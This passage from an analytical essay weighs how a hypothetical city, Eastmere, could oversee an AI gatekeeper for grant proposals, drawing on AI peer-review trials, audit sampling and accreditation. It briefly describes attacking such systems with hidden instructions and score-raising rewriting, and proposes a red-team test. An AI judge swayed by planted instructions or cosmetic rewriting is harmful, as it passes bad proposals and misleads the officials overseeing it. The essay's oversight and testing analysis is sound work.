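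*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) suggests that mathematicians who no longer have to verify proofs line by line can use the time saved by mechanical checking to concentrate on whether a result is significant. Eastmere's officials could likewise leave the sums to software and spend longer on whether the city should fund the club at all.

### Advice in place of a veto

If the model can only advise, a mistaken objection no longer stops a good grant by itself. How much the city gains depends on how well officials can tell the model's sound objections from its mistaken ones. If they accepted 70% of its objections to bad grants and 40% of its objections to good ones, they would drop 67 bad grants and 19 good ones. The city would then fund 29 more good grants and 29 more bad ones than under the veto.

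If officials acted on a random half of the objections, they would drop 48 bad grants and 24 good ones. That is half as many of each as under the veto, so the ratio of bad to good would still be two to one.

Conferences that use AI in peer review mostly use it only to advise people. Under AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), people made all decisions, and senior committee members were responsible for removing harmful content from the AI reviews. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes software that flags poor reviews, and warns that it can flag acceptable reviews and miss poor ones. People can easily forget that warning when the software is usually right.

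*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial of a mild form of AI assistance. The trial covered papers at ICML 2026 whose authors would accept reviewers using language models. The researchers randomly assigned a tenth of these, 1,686 papers, to a policy that banned such use, and left the other 15,191 under one that allowed help with reading and wording. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, a difference easily small enough to be due to chance, and average scores were almost identical.

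The two groups' use of models differed less than their policies did. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model anyway, and 36.5% of those with limited permission admitted at least one forbidden use. The policies still affected behaviour somewhat. Among randomly assigned reviewers, a detector classed 48% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive policy. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that help with reading and wording doesn't change decisions much. It didn't test the effect of a model's verdict, because neither policy allowed reviewers to ask for one.

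### Overrides and a second reader

An institution that wants to keep the veto can make it easy to override. This would help most in emergencies, such as when the river floods and the city needs pumps. When the head of parks had to spend two hours on an explanation, overriding was worthwhile only if she or he was at least 75% sure the model was wrong. Requiring only a one-sentence explanation that takes fifteen minutes lowers that threshold to 53%.

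A log of overrides lets the city find officials who use overrides to favour friends, and criteria that officials keep rejecting. But it also exposes honest officials to blame. If logging makes a bad override as unwelcome to an official as ten hours' work, up from four, the threshold rises again, to 73%. The city could limit this by studying patterns across many overrides and investigating an individual only when a pattern looks suspicious. NeurIPS goes further in its reviewing experiment, logging every exchange between reviewer and model but replacing names with random codes. That protects reviewers, but a city that did the same couldn't use the log to catch a corrupt official.

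Logs are more informative when they show what people thought without a model's help. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use a model for any part of their text to file their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. The conference's senior chairs can then compare the original assessment with the final text. Eastmere could ask officials to record a verdict before they see the model's. But someone who wants to save time can have a chatbot write the "original" assessment too. ICLR treats this as misrepresentation but can't reliably detect it.

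An officer whose page the model refused may gain more from an appeal to a person than from a log. Not telling that person the model's verdict avoids the anchoring that affected Shanghai's prosecutors. Suppose a second official, as accurate as the first and with independent errors, reads all 144 grants that the first official approved and the model refused. The second official would restore 38 of the 48 good grants and 29 of the 96 bad ones. The city would then have about 470 good grants and 53 bad ones. It would have 432 good and 24 bad under a veto with no appeal, and 480 good and 120 bad with no gatekeeper.

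The assumption of independence matters a great deal because the first official approved all 144 of these grants. A colleague who thinks the same way would restore them all, so the gate would stop none of them. An appeal reader from another department, or one who visits the riverbank, would be a better choice than the person at the next desk.

Hiding the model's verdict from the reader is also hard. If the reader receives only refused pages, they can tell that the model refused each one. Eastmere would have to mix in certified pages, and adding an equal number would raise the work from 288 hours to 576, at two hours a page. A reader who never sees the model's objections may also miss a real fault, such as a cost counted twice in the budget. To help catch such faults, the reader could decide first, then see the objections and decide again, with both decisions kept on file.

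### Random audits

Including certified pages in the appeal pile would also provide an audit, the main defence against false passes that nobody complains about. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60% to 65% of the mistakes made by its three best small AI judges were wrong answers accepted as correct. A city whose gatekeeper erred in the same way would miss most of its mistakes if it investigated only complaints about refusals.

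A European scandal over breast implants shows the danger of auditing only what an applicant submits. The French manufacturer PIP filled implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, was certifying its products. As Langenbucher recounts, a patient argued that TÜV should have made unannounced inspections, and that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make such inspections or examine such records. German courts then cleared TÜV, while French courts found it negligent for the same conduct. EU rules now require unannounced visits. An AI gatekeeper that reads only an officer's written reasons is in a similar position to a certifier that relies on what the manufacturer submits.

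Suppose Eastmere wants to know what share of its certified proposals are bad. (This differs from the model's 20% pass rate for bad proposals, because it counts errors among certificates.) If officials sign whatever the model certifies, the share is 80 out of 620, or 13%. The council guesses 15% and wants an estimate within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The standard formula for the number of certificates that auditors must draw at random is

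n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

where p is the expected share and e the margin of error. With p = 0.15 and e = 0.05, n is 3.84 × 0.1275 ÷ 0.0025, or 196. The city needs fewer if it only wants to know about one year's 620 certificates, because the sample is then a large part of the whole.

| Margin of error | Sample from an unlimited stream | Sample from 620 certificates | Hours for the smaller sample, at two hours each |
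|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 49 | 46 | 92 |
| 5 points | 196 | 150 | 300 |
| 2.5 points | 784 | 347 | 694 |

The middle row means re-examining about a quarter of the year's certificates, which would take one person seven and a half weeks. This gives a reasonable annual figure, but spread over the year it comes to only about 12 audits a month, far too few to show whether last month's software update made the gatekeeper more lenient.

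The formula also assumes that auditors are always right. If they are only as accurate as Eastmere's officials, they will pass 30% of bad grants and reject 20% of good ones. If 15% of grants were truly bad, the auditors would report 27.5% (0.15 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.20). The city could correct for this if it knew the auditors' error rates, but it would then need about 1,225 audits to reach the same five-point margin. It would do better to have auditors visit the club and fetch the police records, though this takes more than two hours a case.

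Checking the model's refusals requires a separate sample. On Eastmere's figures, the model refuses 380 grants, of which 60 are good, and estimating that share to within five percentage points would take another 134 readings. Even a careful reader can only guess what a refused grant would have achieved. The city could find out by funding a few refused grants at random and tracking the results. But two-thirds of the grants that officials approve and the model refuses are bad, so a test with ten grants of $80,000 each would spend roughly $530,000 on bad ones.

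### Second models and other kinds of check

A second model from another supplier costs little, gives the city a backup during an outage, and makes it harder for one supplier's staff to control the verdicts. It does less to prevent mistakes, because different models share many of their errors. Suppose two equally accurate models must both approve each grant. If they miss the same bad grants but wrongly refuse good ones independently of each other, adding the second model would block 43 more good grants and no more bad ones.

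A different kind of check might help more than a different model. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) adds mechanical tests to the translation of mathematics into Lean, such as trying out numbers and looking for contradictory premises. These tests caught mistakes that every LLM judge in the study had missed. In *ProofPatch*, however, letting the strictest mechanical evidence overrule the judge raised accuracy only from 84.5% to 84.7%. The benefit seems to depend on whether the judge already notices what the mechanical test would find. For Eastmere, checking the police records should add more than another reading of the page, because it supplies information that isn't on the page.

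### Published criteria and fixed versions

Publishing the criteria helps honest officers and small departments, but it also makes the criteria easier to game. Langenbucher proposes a compromise for companies that audit AI systems. They would publish their general testing methods but report only a certificate or score for each client. Langenbucher acknowledges that auditors would lose the commercial value of methods they developed, and that publication could fix standards in place too early.

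Eastmere could adapt this by publishing its criteria but keeping secret which pages it will audit and which claims it will check. An officer who invents a figure for July vandalism would know that the page needs a figure, but not whether anyone will check it with the police. Honest proposers would still get most of the benefit, though the checks would have to be frequent enough to deter dishonest ones.

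Criteria are of little use if the model that applies them can change without notice. The contract could require the supplier to keep the same version running and give about 60 days' notice before replacing it. During that time the city could run old pages through the new version and see which verdicts change. The city would pay for two versions at once and keep the older model's faults for longer. Lean's users face the same choice. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend staying on one version so that results remain comparable, but anyone who had done so on a release with the false-success bug would have kept the bug.

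Even a fixed version can give different verdicts on the same page. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI-generated reviews of conference papers. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten repetitions for only 56.5% of papers. Many of the changes may have been too small to affect a decision, but an officer whose page narrowly failed could resubmit it unchanged and hope for a better score. Eastmere could average the scores from several runs of each page, which would reduce random variation but not any systematic bias.

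### Accrediting the gatekeeper

The council's staff may not be able to judge whether a supplier has done any of this properly. Langenbucher mainly proposes licensing those who assess AI systems, modelled on the "notified bodies" that assess some high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. A notified body must be independent of the company it assesses and that company's competitors. It must not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement, and its staff must not have helped to design or market such systems. New York City's law on hiring software is weaker because it requires an independent auditor but no licence.

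For Eastmere, this would mean buying only a gatekeeper that an accredited body had tested. That would address the conflict of interest when a supplier also sells the city drafting software, and make it harder to choose a model merely because it rarely refuses approval. Langenbucher also wants a committee between the auditor and the client's managers, like the audit committees that company boards have. In Eastmere, a council committee could receive the test results directly, so that the mayor's office couldn't suppress them.

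Accreditation would be expensive because few people are qualified to do it. Langenbucher notes that independence and knowledge of AI are hard to find together. Auditors also have no agreed test for whether a model judges grant proposals well, as they do for whether a set of accounts is complete. And the public tends to assume that a certificate covers more than the auditor examined. For example, an auditor may have tested the gatekeeper only for bias between neighbourhoods, but residents will hear that the system is "accredited".

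Langenbucher argues against using strict liability to keep the accreditor honest. Making it pay for every mistake might seem simpler, but the standards are still vague, and an accreditor that can't predict what a court will call an error has reason to demand too much. Banks already behave this way when they file defensive reports for fear of fines.

### Expiry dates

Dependence on the AI system grows over time as officials lose practice and proposers learn what it approves. The rule requiring certificates could expire after two years, so that the council has to review the audit results and decide whether to renew it. Individual certificates could expire after six months, so that a department couldn't use an argument approved last summer to justify paying a club that has since closed.

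Both kinds of expiry have drawbacks. Short-lived certificates mean more paperwork for projects that fall behind schedule for innocent reasons. The rule itself could lapse, removing a useful check, because the council was too busy or deadlocked to renew it. Or the council could start renewing it automatically, especially if the supplier lobbies for renewal and nobody remembers how to manage without the system.

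To keep the option of working without the gatekeeper, Eastmere could let officials alone decide a random tenth of its grants. Officials would stay in practice, and the city would have a comparison group for the renewal vote. On the earlier figures, and assuming errors are independent, exempting 100 grants a year would let through about 10 bad grants and about 5 good ones that the gatekeeper would have stopped.

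### Tests before deployment

The council could also demand evidence before giving a model any power. Baumann and colleagues say that an automated peer review system must preserve the variety of expert opinion and resist gaming. They also propose three requirements for putting an AI tool into use.

- The organisers must attack the system themselves, both with hidden instructions and with the kind of automatic rewriting that raised papers' scores.
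- The system must have proven accuracy and an acceptable rate of false alarms. Baumann and colleagues cite rates as high as 35% for current tools that look for errors in papers.
- The organisers must publish the instructions, the model version and how the tool fits into the process.

Eastmere could run the first test in an afternoon by having a language model rewrite 100 refused pages without adding any facts, then counting how many pass. The third requirement conflicts somewhat with the first, because published instructions make this rewriting easier. Baumann and colleagues say publication lets outsiders audit the system and look for biases. They also argue that a tool meeting both of their conditions would still not be ready to replace people, because a community would have to decide who answers for the tool's failures.

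*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026) compared AI reviews with human reviews that were written by well-paid experts and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure the study could construct. King and Worthington also cite two earlier comparisons with conflicting results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles at *BMJ Open*. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were which preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. Strong results for AI reviewers weaken the objection that their reviews are inaccurate. They don't answer the objections about gaming and variety, because a reviewer can write excellent reports on honest papers and still be easy to fool, or make the same points as every other copy of itself.

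Two trials now under way should add evidence on AI advice. The NeurIPS 2026 experiment compares reviewers working alone with reviewers who can consult a model. The area chairs who oversee the reviews assess them without knowing which method produced them. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

The ICML trial suggests one reason for caution about that measure. Area chairs rated reviews of papers under the permissive policy 0.08 points higher on average, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. But those reviews were about 7% longer, and adjusting for length halved the difference. If area chairs at NeurIPS also tend to reward length, a model that makes reviews longer will seem to improve them.

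The other trial, at the 2026 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), shows authors an AI review of their paper only after they have finished answering the human reviews. University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026) describes an anonymous, voluntary survey on how useful and accurate the AI reviews are. The survey does not affect decisions. This design protects authors from a bad AI review. Its weakness is that authors judge criticism of their own work, and those who volunteer may have stronger opinions than the rest. The trial's organisers had not published results by early December either.

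Neither trial lets a model block a paper, so neither can measure false blocks under a veto. Eastmere could estimate them better by running its gatekeeper silently for six months, recording a verdict on every page without telling anyone or acting on it. The city could later compare these verdicts with how the funded grants turned out. This would delay any benefit by half a year. It would also make the gatekeeper look better than it will be in use, because officers don't start tailoring their writing to a model until their money depends on it.
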